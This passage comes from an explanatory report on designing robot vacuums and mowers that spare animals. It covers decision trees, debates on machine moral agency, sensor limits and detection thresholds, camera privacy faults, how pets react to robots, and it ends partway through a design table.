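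The robot would also message the owner about a young tarantula, if it could tell the tarantula from a house spider. This is why it checks for terrarium animals before it checks the list of pests. In a home without tarantulas, the robot might send the owner a picture of an ordinary spider, which would be annoying but harmless.

The question about fear is the weakest. A frightened cat may flee or freeze, and a camera may not distinguish a frozen cat from a resting one. If the robot fails to tell them apart, it would go round the frightened cat at a distance and might frighten it further. Adding a question such as "Is it afraid?" would not solve this, because the robot cannot reliably answer it.

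The tree also has to work with the robot's other software. Bendel notes that the moral rules could conflict with the module that operates the robot. For example, the battery may be nearly empty while the cat is asleep in a narrow corridor between the robot and its charger. The navigation software may send the robot toward the charger anyway. To protect the cat, the animal rules have to take priority, even if the battery runs out.

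### Is this only obstacle avoidance?

Robot vacuums already avoid chair legs, and many stop to protect the motor when a brush jams. An engineer could add lizards to the list of obstacles without mentioning morality.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, make a general version of this argument. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that can reason morally about a situation without a person's direct input, in a way that goes beyond safety and security. They point out that lawnmowers and lift doors can also injure people. Manufacturers deal with this by fitting guards and sensors or limiting where people use them, and nobody thinks a lift door needs moral reasoning. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, designers should speak of "safe robots".

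Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but they do not expect it to reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that calling a machine "moral" encourages people to believe it has feelings or cares about them. LADYBIRD's alarm carries this risk, because people could easily think a robot is upset when it cries out in a woman's voice on meeting a ladybird.

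When Bendel says that a robot decides, he means that it selects one of the options it has been given, neither freely nor consciously. He does not claim that it has feelings or reasons about ethics. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas describes such machines in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019). The machines follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The rules come from ethical principles that only the programmers use.

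*Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* summarises James Moor's classification of ethical agents. The design of an implicit ethical agent constrains it to comply with moral standards, whereas an explicit ethical agent can justify what it does. LADYBIRD is at most an implicit agent, because the robot would behave exactly as before if somebody deleted all the annotations from its decision tree.

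*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) aims at an agent that infers its moral obligations from reasons and acts in line with them. This might help a robot that often meets situations its designers did not foresee. For a vacuum cleaner that can only stop, wait, turn or send a message, a fixed decision tree is probably enough, and it is much easier to check.

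Philosophers also disagree about whether any machine could be a moral agent in a fuller sense. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that virtue requires acting for the right reasons, which artificial agents cannot do because they lack the necessary experience. *Moral zombies* discusses the opposing functionalist view, that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. On that view, a machine would have to respond appropriately to moral reasons, minimise harm and change its behaviour when criticised. LADYBIRD would still not qualify, because although it avoids one kind of harm, it cannot respond to an argument that it should spare spiders.

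Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the Poulsen and colleagues paper, gives a stronger reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. He argues that if a task requires moral judgement when people do it, automating the task gives the machine a moral role. Vacuuming a floor rarely requires such judgement, but a person who finds a lizard in front of the vacuum has to decide what to do. If the manufacturer gives the robot no rule for lizards, the robot will still do something, and the lizard may die as a result.

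Fossa considers programming machines to freeze in such situations, but thinks this would make them less appealing because they would no longer work on their own. LADYBIRD does roughly this when it stops for a ladybird. The drawback would be serious for a car in traffic but is small for a vacuum cleaner, and going round the insect reduces it further.

Adam Poulsen thinks a robot can have both safety features and moral rules, as long as safety comes first. He describes a wheelchair that lets an impatient patient steer but takes back control if the patient is about to hit someone. The extended tree starts with the jam check for the same reason. If a paw might be caught in the brush, the robot should stop before it considers anything else.

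A robot vacuum also differs from a lift door in that its designer has to decide whether it should stop for a ladybird, a spider or a clothes moth. A lift door should stop for anybody, so its designer has no such choice to make. Calling the robot "safe" does not answer the question, because a robot that is safe for ladybirds may still kill spiders.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this and say that the designer, not the robot, makes the moral choice. Rosas's account of implicit agents and Bendel's description of what he means by a decision both fit that answer. For a robot as simple as LADYBIRD, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call it. Ben Byford, who also contributed to the replies, regards such arguments as semantic because the machine may do the same thing either way. He is right about its behaviour, but buyers may draw different conclusions from the label. Someone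 who buys an "animal-friendly" vacuum cleaner could reasonably expect it to spare spiders, and would be wrong if the manufacturer had kept Bendel's exception.

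## Recognising animals and allowing for mistakes

In the extended decision tree, the robot checks whether an object in its path could be an animal, and then whether it is a pet, a terrarium animal or a pest. It has to judge this from its sensor readings and will sometimes be wrong. Its designer therefore needs to know which animals each sensor misses, and how likely it must be that an object is an animal before the robot stops or turns away.

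### What the sensors pick up

In *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, a guide from the review site RTINGS, Lanctot distinguishes between detecting an obstacle and recognising it. A robot that only detects obstacles has to treat them all alike, and keeping well away from all of them would leave large areas of floor dirty. If it can also recognise them, it can keep well away from pet waste but pass close to a shoe.

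The table shows what each sensor would probably register if the animal lay still. The entries are inferences from how the sensors work.

| Sensor | Sleeping cat | Motionless lizard | Ladybird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | Contact, the same as with a chair leg | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Turret laser | An obstacle | Nothing | Nothing |
| Forward depth sensor | A large rounded shape | A low bump, if it stands out from the floor | Usually nothing |
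| Heat-and-motion sensor | Little, because the cat is still | Nothing | Nothing |
| Thermal camera | A warm patch | Nothing, unless it has been basking | Nothing |
| Camera with recognition software | A cat | A lizard, if the software has learned what one looks like | A ladybird, but only at close range |

A depth sensor measures the distance to many points in front of the robot, and software decides which points belong to the floor. The floor-cleaning machine in *Robot Perception of Static and Dynamic Objects with an Autonomous Floor Scrubber* (2020) fits a flat plane to the points and treats anything that sticks out as an obstacle. Real floors are uneven, so its designers allowed some tolerance. On a carpet, that tolerance could easily cause the machine to miss a ladybird and perhaps a small lizard. The machine then learns the floor's usual pattern and treats whatever differs from it as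 dirt. It would probably mistake a ladybird it had missed as an obstacle for dirt, and drive over it to clean it up.

On polished floors, a robot may also mistake the reflection of a plant or a person for an object. Xue, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera*, use the robot's movement to tell the two apart. Their software uses wheel readings to calculate how each point on the floor should shift between two pictures. A real obstacle shifts like a point above the floor, while a reflection shifts like a point below it. The method outperformed the alternatives they tested on 15 scenes with reflective floors, but it was intended for obstacles such as charging cables and wallets.

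Sensors that find animals by their heat can miss many of them. Ecologists have relied on such sensors for years in camera traps, which are cameras left outdoors to photograph passing wildlife. Most use a passive infrared sensor, which reacts when something warmer or cooler than its surroundings moves across its view. Corva, Semianiw and colleagues (2022), in *A Smart Camera Trap for Detection of Endotherms and Ectotherms*, put the necessary temperature difference at 2.7 °C. Reptiles, amphibians and insects take their temperature largely from their surroundings and rarely differ from them by as much as 3 °C, so these sensors often miss them. The sensors are unreliable even with warm animals. *Limitations of recreational camera traps for wildlife management and conservation research* compared such traps with cameras that took pictures at regular intervals, and found that the traps had missed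 up to 68% of the animal activity.

The sensor would do even worse on a robot vacuum. As the robot drove, every radiator and sunlit patch of floor would move across the sensor's view and could set it off. A thermal camera avoids this by measuring the temperature across a whole scene, so it can pick out a sleeping cat, but not a lizard that is as cool as the skirting board.

That leaves the lizard's appearance, which an ordinary camera can record if it has enough pixels. Corva and colleagues built a trap that uses a camera in place of the heat sensor. The camera looks straight down from about 32 centimetres, and each pixel covers about half a millimetre of ground. The smallest animal it can detect measures 6 by 6 millimetres, roughly the size of a ladybird. If a robot's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and sees a strip of floor twice as wide as the strip's distance from the robot, the robot would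 have to come within about 45 centimetres of a ladybird to see it in the same detail. At 30 centimetres a second, it would then have a second and a half to react before reaching the ladybird.

The trap also stays in one place, so its software can compare each picture with the empty background and look for changes. A robot could do this only while standing still, and it would find only animals that moved. A small, cold-blooded animal that keeps still is the hardest to find, because it gives off no useful heat and barely rises above the floor. The robot's software has to recognise it from shape and colour alone, often against a patterned rug.

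### The HAPPY HEDGEHOG mower

In 2019–20, a team led by Bendel built HAPPY HEDGEHOG, the lawnmower prototype that followed LADYBIRD, to recognise hedgehogs and stop mowing for them. It used two methods that the LADYBIRD prototype lacked. According to Robophilosophy's *Robots that Spare Animals*, these were thermal recognition and image recognition based on machine learning, in which software learns from example pictures.

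Thermal imaging and image recognition work well together. A thermal image can show that something in the grass is warm, but a hedgehog, a cat and a sun-warmed stone may look alike. Image recognition can tell them apart, and it has fewer objects to classify if the thermal image has already ruled out everything cold. This works well in principle for a hedgehog, which is warm-blooded and tends to curl up when threatened, so it stays in view. Indoors, the same combination could help with a hamster, but it would be harmful for a lizard, because the heat check would rule the lizard out before image recognition was applied.

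Robophilosophy's summary of the project mentions "obvious weaknesses" and possible improvements, but gives no figures for how many hedgehogs the mower found or how often it stopped for something else. The prototype is therefore evidence that a small team could combine the two methods in one machine, but not that the machine would protect hedgehogs in a real garden.

### What robots on sale can recognise

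Manufacturers advertise long lists of objects their robots can recognise. Fortune (2025) reported claims that Roborock's newly launched Saros Z70, a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm, could identify more than 100 kinds of object and learn up to 50 more. Its camera was also supposed to recognise pets, photograph them when they came to investigate, and search the home for a hiding cat or dog. The search function might be a drawback for a cat that had hidden from the robot.

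Independent tests show that the better robot vacuums have become good at avoiding objects on the floor. In Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026*, the top-ranked robot avoided all 24 objects on a standard course, and the next four each avoided 23. Vacuum Wars buys the robots it tests, though it may earn a commission when readers buy through its links. The objects include cords, shoes, fabric, toys and imitation pet waste. The RTINGS course that Lanctot describes is similar, with shoes, socks, two cables, a steel pet bowl and fake pet waste. Neither site lists an animal or a model of one among its objects.

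The results are still relevant to animals, because a flat sock is about as low as a lizard and a loose cable is somewhat like a thin snake. A robot that avoids both objects would probably avoid the animals too, even without recognising them. Vacuum Wars found that thin, flexible and low objects were among the hardest to avoid, especially where they blended into the floor, and many lizards fit that description. Neither course includes anything as small as a ladybird.

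The emphasis on pet waste reflects what owners complain about, and it affects what the software learns. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents a collection of dog-waste photographs, reports that the manufacturer iRobot trained one of its Roomba models on its own annotated pictures of indoor pet waste. To the authors' knowledge, iRobot's pictures are not public. Outsiders also cannot easily check which animals a company's training pictures include. A robot trained on thousands of pictures of cables and none of geckos may avoid a gecko as an unknown object, or may mistake it for a piece of cable.

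### Why most alarms are false

Even a good recogniser will raise mostly false alarms if the animal is rare. As an invented example, suppose a robot meets 10,000 objects in a month, counting every crumb, sock and cable, and 5 of them are ladybirds. It stops for 95% of the ladybirds and wrongly stops for 1% of everything else.

The robot would stop for 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 ladybirds and for 0.01 × 9,995 = 99.95 other things, so only about one stop in 22 would be for a ladybird.

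A manufacturer could honestly call this robot 99% accurate, because it makes the right decision about 99% of the objects. A robot that never stopped for anything would be wrong only five times and would score 99.95%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because almost none of the objects are ladybirds, so a robot can score well without looking for them.

The camera trap that Corva and colleagues built also worked less well in the field than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, a motor moved a plastic object in front of it every half hour, and its accuracy was 0.99. In two Australian parks, the traps recorded 85,870 short clips. The team checked 6,135 of them by hand and found no animal in about 75%. Only 17 showed a reptile. Rarity was part of the reason, but unlike the laboratory, the parks also had moving shadows, leaves and grass. The team had made the traps very sensitive so that they would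 not miss small animals.

Better detection of ladybirds would hardly help the invented robot. Even if it detected all five, it would still stop about 100 times a month for something else. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce those stops to about ten, so roughly one stop in three would be for a ladybird. A second picture is of limited help, because a red button that looks like a ladybird in the first will probably look like one in the second. Waiting two minutes, as the extended tree suggests when there is no room to go round, provides a different kind of evidence, because the robot can see whether the object moves.

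### When the robot should stop

Whether a hundred false alarms are acceptable depends on how much trouble each one causes. A half-minute detour causes very little, but a hundred messages to an owner at work would be intolerable. The designer has to compare this trouble with the harm that could result when the robot fails to detect an animal.

The risks of stopping needlessly and of missing an animal can be compared exactly. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the object is an animal, c the cost of a needless stop and h the harm of a miss, and assume that correct decisions have zero cost.

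- If the robot stops, it does so needlessly with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c.
- If it carries on, it hits an animal with probability p, so the expected cost is ph.

Stopping is better when ph is greater than (1 − p)c. Adding pc to both sides gives p(c + h) > c, so the robot should stop when

p > c / (c + h).

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating everyone with at least a 5% risk of a disease amounts to judging an untreated case 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Any threshold implies a similar judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other, even if an engineer chose it only because it seemed to work.

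The next table applies the rule to the three animals in the flat, again with invented values. One unit is the inconvenience of a short detour. A suspected lizard causes more inconvenience because the robot stops cleaning the room and messages the owner. The ladybird's 30 is the harm if ladybirds can suffer, set at 300, multiplied by a one in ten chance that they can.

| Animal | Needless response (c) | Harm of a miss (h) | Respond when p is above |
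|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 200, for a fright and sometimes a trapped tail | 0.5% |
| Lizard | 10 | 1,000, for serious injury or death | 1% |
| Ladybird | 1 | 30 | 3.2% |

When the invented robot raises a ladybird alarm, the probability that it has found one is about 4.5%. This is above the 3.2% threshold, so the robot should go round, even though it will be wrong 21 times out of 22. Someone who put the chance that ladybirds can suffer at one in twenty would halve the harm, h, to 15. The threshold would then rise to 6.25%, and the robot should carry on when it sees the same picture. For an owner who does not care about ladybirds, h is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the robot never stops for one.

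A robot that mistakes a ladybird for a clothes moth will kill the ladybird, which is worse than letting one moth go by mistake. The robot should therefore run over an insect only when it is very likely to be a pest.

The rule depends on several simplifications. It ignores the inconvenience of a detour when the animal is real. If that inconvenience is c either way, the threshold becomes c/h, which is almost the same when h is large. The rule also assumes that stopping prevents the harm, which is true for the ladybird but doubtful for a cat that is afraid of the robot's noise. The biggest practical difficulty is estimating p. Recognition software usually gives each object a score, and a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance. If half the training pictures showed ladybirds, the scores may be much too high on a real floor, where ladybirds are rare, so the manufacturer has to correct for that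 rarity.

Better measurement would improve p, and to some extent c, but it cannot settle h. A vet can say how badly a brush injures a lizard, but no measurement shows how many minutes of cleaning the lizard's leg is worth. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) cites a conclusion by Kraemer and colleagues that people with different values may have good reason to design the same algorithm differently. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the same point about thresholds, which reflect how a decision-maker weighs one kind of error against the other. With a robot vacuum, the owner also bears the false alarms while the animal bears the misses.

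A robot that allowed no risk to animals could never move, so even a defender of animal rights would have to accept some threshold, though probably a much lower one than most owners would choose. Some people would still object to weighing that risk against time saved, because if a lizard has a right not to be killed for the sake of a clean floor, no number of saved minutes could justify the risk.

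At the other extreme, a robot with no rule for lizards behaves as though h were zero whenever it takes one for dirt.

### The privacy cost of watching for pets

The camera a household robot uses to find a lizard can also film the people in the home. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, found he could see live pictures from nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* explains that DJI's server recognised him as a customer but did not restrict him to his own robot. DJI says it fixed the fault with two updates on 10 February 2026.

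Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* describes a similar fault in another company's vacuums, which could expose camera feeds and maps of the home. An attacker would first have to take a security certificate from one robot by hand, but could then reach other robots through the company's servers. The researcher who found the fault reported it in March 2026, and the company had not fixed it when the article appeared.

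Many people dislike the idea of such a camera even when nobody breaks in. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, surveyed 62 people online, and 66% would not let a robot scan everything in their private spaces clearly. They preferred a camera that takes coarse pictures to one that takes sharp pictures and blurs them afterwards. For faces and identity cards, most found 32 by 32 pixels or fewer acceptable and leaned towards 16 by 16 when asked their preference. Participants in a second survey of 149 people chose coarser pictures as the robot came closer to something private. Both groups had an average age of about 27, so older owners may feel differently.

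Coarse pictures would protect the residents' privacy but make the smallest animals hard to detect. With the same wide view as before, each pixel in a picture 32 pixels across, taken from 30 centimetres away, would cover a width of nearly two centimetres. A cat would still be visible, but a lizard 15 centimetres long would be a streak about eight pixels long, and a ladybird would cover less than half a pixel. A better compromise might be to point a sharp camera down at the floor, where it would capture lizards but few faces or screens.

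Another option is to process pictures on the robot instead of sending them to the manufacturer. According to Engadget, Matic states in its privacy policy that processing takes place on the robot and that maps go to the owner's app over the home network. When owners use the app away from home, the policy allows data to pass through an encrypted cloud connection if they have agreed to it. An owner at work would need that connection to see the robot's picture of an escaped lizard. Sending a single picture with the owner's agreement is much less risky than a live video feed.

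Even if a robot keeps its pictures to itself, the data it derives from them and passes to other software can reveal private information. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, tested what an attacker could learn from such data. In simulated homes, three kinds of map worked equally well for navigation, but an attacker could match a map to the right home between 53% and 97% of the time, depending on the kind. When the robot had to reach a particular object, replacing the object's name with an area on the map made the object much harder to identify, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Similarly, a robot vacuum that plans its route through a cloud service could send the area to avoid without the word "cat".

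A buyer can also choose a robot without a camera. The people Huang and colleagues surveyed more often saw depth images as protecting privacy, and depth sensors that use infrared light also work in the dark. Such a robot could go round a cat, and often a lizard, as it would any obstacle. It could not tell the owner which animal it had found, and it would probably treat a ladybird as dirt. Vacuum Wars found that robots relying only on structured light, a type of depth sensor, were among the weaker performers. Engadget points out that a robot without a camera may still send maps and account details to its manufacturer.

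If a household's only animal is a cat, a good depth sensor may be enough to prevent collisions. A camera is more useful where a lizard might escape, but a secure lid on the terrarium would protect the lizard better without the need to film people in the home.

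## Moving, making noise and choosing times around cats and dogs

A robot that recognises a sleeping cat can steer round it, but the cat may still wake and run from the noise or from the way the robot approaches. The designer can change both, and can influence when the robot cleans. Much of the relevant research is on dogs and should be applied to cats only with caution, because a frightened dog often seeks out its owner while a frightened cat tends to hide.

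### Noise in the home

Many dogs are afraid of noise. In *Owner-reported prevalence and severity of fear and anxiety in dogs*, a survey of more than 43,000 dogs, owners rated 43% as at least mildly or moderately fearful of sudden or loud noises, and almost 10% as extremely fearful. Fewer dogs feared strange objects on or near the pavement, with 14% rated at least mildly or moderately fearful and 0.9% extremely so. A robot vacuum is noisy and, at first, strange, and these figures suggest that the noise may be the bigger problem, although a vacuum's hum is steadier than the sound of fireworks.

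Grigg, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Stress-Related Behaviors in Companion Dogs Exposed to Common Household Noises*, asked 386 owners how their dogs responded to sounds inside the home. Of these, 69 (18%) said their dog reacted to appliances such as vacuum cleaners, washing machines and fans, and 12 (3%) reported an extreme reaction. More owners reported reactions to beeping devices such as smoke detectors and phones, with 112 reporting a reaction and 34 an extreme one. The survey gives no separate figure for vacuum cleaners.

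Grigg and colleagues also watched online videos of dogs reacting to household sounds. Robot vacuums appeared in nearly half of the 79 short clips they took from compilations. Across those 79 clips, dogs mostly lunged and barked, though some retreated or flattened their ears. Owners post the most dramatic moments, so the clips cannot show how common such reactions are, and lunging may express excitement as well as fear. The people's behaviour is more worrying, because nobody in the compilation clips expressed concern for the dog, and in a fifth of them somebody was provoking it on purpose.

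Well-meaning owners may also overlook fear. Two-thirds of those surveyed said their dog was not fearful, yet nearly half said it was afraid of loud noises such as fireworks. So a manufacturer that gets few complaints about frightened dogs can't conclude that its robot frightens few dogs.

However, Gin and colleagues, whom Grigg and colleagues cite, found no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol when they played vacuum cleaner sounds to dogs in a veterinary hospital. They took no baseline measurement, though, and the dogs knew the clinic. Unlike a dog left home alone during the day, these dogs also had their owners with them.

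The difference between humming and beeping matters for robot vacuums because many also beep or speak when they start, get stuck or run low on battery. A robot stuck under a bed and beeping every minute would sound much like the smoke detector that upset the dogs in the survey. The LADYBIRD prototype's alarm, a woman's cry, might have been worse, since dogs show distress when they hear a baby cry.

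Pets can hear some sounds that their owners cannot. Grigg and colleagues retell the case of a dog that paced and whined at home for months, until its owners switched off a high-pitched pest repeller that they could not hear. Some robots measure distance with ultrasound, and many cheap sensors of this kind work at about 40 kilohertz, which cats can hear. A weak pulse may not bother a cat, but people cannot hear it, so the manufacturer would have to test it with cats.

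### Machines that move by themselves

There are figures on how dogs react to delivery robots, but not to robot vacuums. For *Exploring Dogs' Reactions when Encountering Delivery Robots in Urban Environment*, Väätäjä, Tapio and Häkkilä (2023) surveyed the owners of 212 dogs that had met robots delivering groceries along pavements during a store's trial. At the first encounter, 61% of the dogs were neutral, 8% avoided the robot and 9% were hostile. About 40% of the dogs that reacted badly, or about 14 dogs (7% of the sample), did not behave more positively later on. The true share may be higher, since owners tend to underrate fear, or lower, if people with frightened dogs were more likely to answer.

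The World Economic Forum's *Guide dogs respond better than many humans to autonomous robots* (2019) describes a trial by the robot maker Starship and a British guide dog charity in which none of the dogs reacted negatively, whether the robot came from the front, from behind or at a road crossing. Most stopped and waited for it. Charities select and train guide dogs to stay calm, so the trial shows that dogs can learn to live with such machines, but not that an ordinary pet will.

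Anxious dogs may react to a robot by moving less, which is easy to miss. In *Effects of Anxiety on Canine Movement in Dog-Robot Interactions*, Zamansky, Bleuer-Elsner and colleagues (2018) filmed 20 dogs at veterinary clinics, ten with a diagnosed anxiety disorder and ten with no known behavioural problems. Each dog was filmed for three minutes while a toy robot the size of a large mug went round in circles. The typical anxious dog was moving in 36% of the video frames, compared with 69% for the typical healthy dog. The paper gives no matching figures for the minutes before the toy started, so anxious dogs may simply move less in a vet's consulting room. Even so, the result is a reason to take seriously the extended decision tree's weakness with animals that freeze instead of fleeing.

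How a machine moves also affects whether a dog treats it more like an animal or an object. Gergely, Petró and colleagues (2013), in *What Are You or Who Are You?*, tested 47 pet dogs, most of them with a remote-controlled car 28 centimetres long. For some dogs the car always drove the same route. For others it had eye spots, varied its route and set off when the dog looked at it. Either way, the car took food to a place the dog could not reach and later brought it back. Dogs looked longer at the responsive car and glanced back and forth more between it and the food, as they do with people who might help them. Only one dog had to drop out because the car made it anxious, but the experimenters had chosen dogs that would work for food, and the car brought them food.

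Other experiments have tested which kinds of movement dogs respond to. *Perception of animate motion in dogs*, a review, lists starting without a push, changing speed and changing direction among the cues that something is alive. It describes a test in which dogs watched videos of an object that either fell from a person's hand or started moving by itself, at a constant or varying speed. The dogs' pupils changed size when the object started by itself or varied its speed, but not in the other cases. Pupil size indicates arousal or attention, not necessarily fear.

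Abdai, Baño Terencio and Miklósi (2017), in *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs*, found that dogs took more interest in objects when one seemed to chase the other than when they moved independently. *Chasing perception in domestic cats and dogs* found that cats can also tell these patterns apart on video, though its experiments could not establish that cats see one of them as a chase. By contrast, *Companion dogs show signs of jealous behaviour toward non-living agents* suggests that a car repeatedly circling a room may look like a mere moving object to a dog, even though it moves by itself.

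A robot vacuum starts by itself, slows down near furniture and turns without warning, so it gives several of the cues at once. When it drives up and down in parallel lanes, it is more like the circling car. If it happens to go the same way as a retreating cat, it may appear to be chasing it, which is a good reason for the tree's rule against following animals.

### A curved path meant to calm a dog

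In *Robot Navigation and Canine Welfare*, Zhang and Smith (2026) tested a robot in a home, expecting it to cause a dog less stress if it curved away than if it drove straight past. They drew on research showing that when dogs approach one another, a straight, head-on approach can signal a threat, while a curved one reduces tension. Väätäjä and colleagues had also suspected that delivery robots upset dogs by driving straight at them and changing their movement suddenly.

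The trial involved one dog, an 11-month-old shepherd mix that lived in the researcher's home. She froze, barked or backed away when she met delivery robots in the neighbourhood, and scored above average for her breed on a questionnaire about fear. The robot was a wheeled platform 25 centimetres long and 18 high. It moved at about 30 centimetres a second, and its motor whirred, but it did not beep. Before the trial, the dog had time to get used to the robot while it stood still.

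Zhang and Smith first measured the animal's alert distance, which is how close the robot could come before she showed a sign of stress. The first time the robot moved, she stood up and retreated when it was about 96 centimetres away, which they attributed to novelty. In the next session she stood and stared at about 60 centimetres. A third session confirmed this distance, so they had the robot begin its curve there.

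The robot's control software could not steer while driving, so Zhang and Smith replaced the curve with straight pieces, and the robot stopped and turned on the spot between them. If a quarter circle of radius r is divided into n pieces of equal length, each piece is 2r sin(45°/n) long. With r = 60 centimetres and n = 3, each piece is 2 × 60 × sin 15°, or about 31 centimetres. The robot stopped to turn four times on each curved pass, including once at each end.

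They alternated straight and curved passes. After each pass, they waited until the dog had all four paws on the ground, was no longer staring at the robot and would accept a treat. They measured recovery time from when the robot left her view until she took the treat.

| Pass | Path | What the dog did | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Stared and froze for about 1 second, backed away, then approached the robot from behind | About 30 seconds |
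| 2 | Curved | Stared and froze for 2–3 seconds, then ran away | About 37 seconds |
| 3 | Straight | Stared for about 5 seconds | About 12 seconds |
| 4 | Curved | Stared and froze for 2–4 seconds, then backed away | About 22 seconds |
| 5 | Straight | Stared for about 1 second | Immediate |
| 6 | Curved | Stared for less than 1 second | Immediate |

In the first two pairs of passes, the dog reacted more strongly to the curved path, which was supposed to calm her. She ran away only on a curved pass, and went to investigate the robot only after a straight one. Each curved pass came after a straight one, so growing familiarity with the robot should have made her calmer on the curve. But a treat may not show that a dog has fully calmed down, and she may still have been on edge from the pass before.

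The differences in recovery were only seven and ten seconds. An observer timed the dog's behaviour while taking notes and could see which path the robot was taking. There was no video to check the times against.

### Legible and predictable motion

Zhang and Smith explain the result with the distinction between predictable and legible motion, which Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa drew in 2013 for people watching robots. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the robot's destination would expect its path. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the destination can work it out from the first part of the path.

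Taking a predictable path can conflict with making it clear early where the robot is going. Suppose a robot's charger is a little to the left of a cat and some way behind it. The straight line to the charger is the predictable path, but for the first two metres the robot will seem to be heading for the cat. Swinging wide to the left at the start makes the trip longer but shows much sooner that the robot is going past.

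Bayes' rule describes how an ideal observer would work this out:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

In an invented example, the observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be coming for it or going past. Robots going past swing wide early 80% of the time, and robots coming for it do so 10% of the time. After an early swing, the probability that the robot is going past rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. Stopping and turning on the spot is unusual for either goal, so the observer learns little from it.

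On this account, the dog learned what to expect from the straight path because the robot did the same thing each time. The curve was supposed to be legible, but the stops broke it into abrupt movements that didn't show where the robot was going and were unlike anything she had seen before. This explanation fits an incident in the delivery robot survey, in which a dog walked up to a stationary robot to investigate and became frightened and aggressive when the robot suddenly drove off.

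Her reaction may have a simpler explanation. A curved pass took about 15.6 seconds and a straight one 13.3, and Zhang and Smith accept that the extra time near the robot may alone have made her reaction worse. A motor that kept stopping and starting close by may also have startled her, even if she inferred nothing about where the robot was going. Nobody knows whether dogs interpret a machine's movements as Dragan and colleagues say people do.

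The robot may also have begun its curve too late. It drove straight until it was 60 centimetres away, the distance at which the dog already showed signs of stress, so the dog could not see earlier that the robot would turn aside. A smooth curve starting at two metres would have been a fairer test of legible motion.

Zhang and Smith could not tell from one dog which explanation is right. They needed to compare her reactions to a smooth curve and a straight path with the same number of stops, but by the fifth and sixth passes she hardly reacted to either path. She had habituated, meaning that her reaction had weakened as the robot kept passing without harming her. This was good for the dog, but it prevented the comparison. She was also more fearful than most dogs, so a calmer one might have ignored both paths from the start.

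Zhang and Smith regard their platform as a poor substitute for a delivery robot, which is much bigger and travels several times faster. It was more like a robot vacuum without the suction noise, because it was small and moved slowly across a hard floor in the dog's own home. The path that frightened the dog most was also the most like ordinary robot vacuuming, since the robot stopped and turned on the spot, as many robot vacuums do at the end of a lane.

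### How Cat Royale protected its cats

The three cats in *Cat Royale* showed no signs of stress around a robot arm, but the arm was only a small part of what the designers provided. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest. The cats were a parent and two offspring that were used to living together. They had five days to settle in, then spent two three-hour sessions a day in the enclosure for twelve days. Their owner moved to the studio so that they would have a familiar person there.

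The designers chose a light, weak arm that could lift half a kilogram and reach 76 centimetres, so the cats could easily get away from it. They placed food, litter trays and sleeping areas beyond its reach. They also built dens, high perches and raised walkways so the cats could watch or leave. A cat expert and a vet advised on the design.

People also supervised every movement. A computer proposed games, and an artist approved or rejected each one. The artists rejected 226, some because they were repetitive and others because a cat had already eaten enough treats. The arm moved only while an operator held down a button. When a feather boa caught on a pipe that might have broken and hit the cats, the operator released the button, then moved the arm's joints one at a time from the control room to free the boa.

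A welfare officer scored each cat's stress every 15 minutes over 72 hours, using signs such as the ears, tail and pupils. The scale ran from 1 (fully relaxed) to 7 (terrified). The officer never had to intervene, and nobody needed the emergency stop to protect a cat. The cats waited at the enclosure door as if they wanted to go in. Schneiders and colleagues did not formally evaluate whether the cats enjoyed themselves, but the team, the officer and the owner all thought they did.

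The arm also brought toys, which the cats chased. In the session that the paper describes as typical, they seemed uninterested in the arm itself. A vacuum cleaner brings no toys and makes more noise, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to one.

The layout of the room is the easiest part to copy. A shelf or cat tree gives a cat somewhere to watch from, and many robots let the owner mark no-go areas on the map. An owner could mark off the litter tray, the food bowls and the space under the bed. This matters more with a vacuum than with the arm, because the arm stayed in one place and a vacuum will drive into any gap it fits.

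The supervision is much harder to reproduce. Schneiders and colleagues doubt that the installation could move into ordinary homes, partly because it needed so many people. They argue that somebody must still take responsibility for the animals' welfare. At home that person is the owner, who is often out when the robot runs.

### Design choices for a robot vacuum

The next table gives a suggestion for each choice a designer or owner has to make. None comes from a trial of robot vacuums, so even those with some supporting evidence rest partly on inference.

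| Choice | Near a cat or dog | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Drive in continuous curves, without stopping or turning on the spot | Weak evidence: one dog in the pilot and one incident in the survey |
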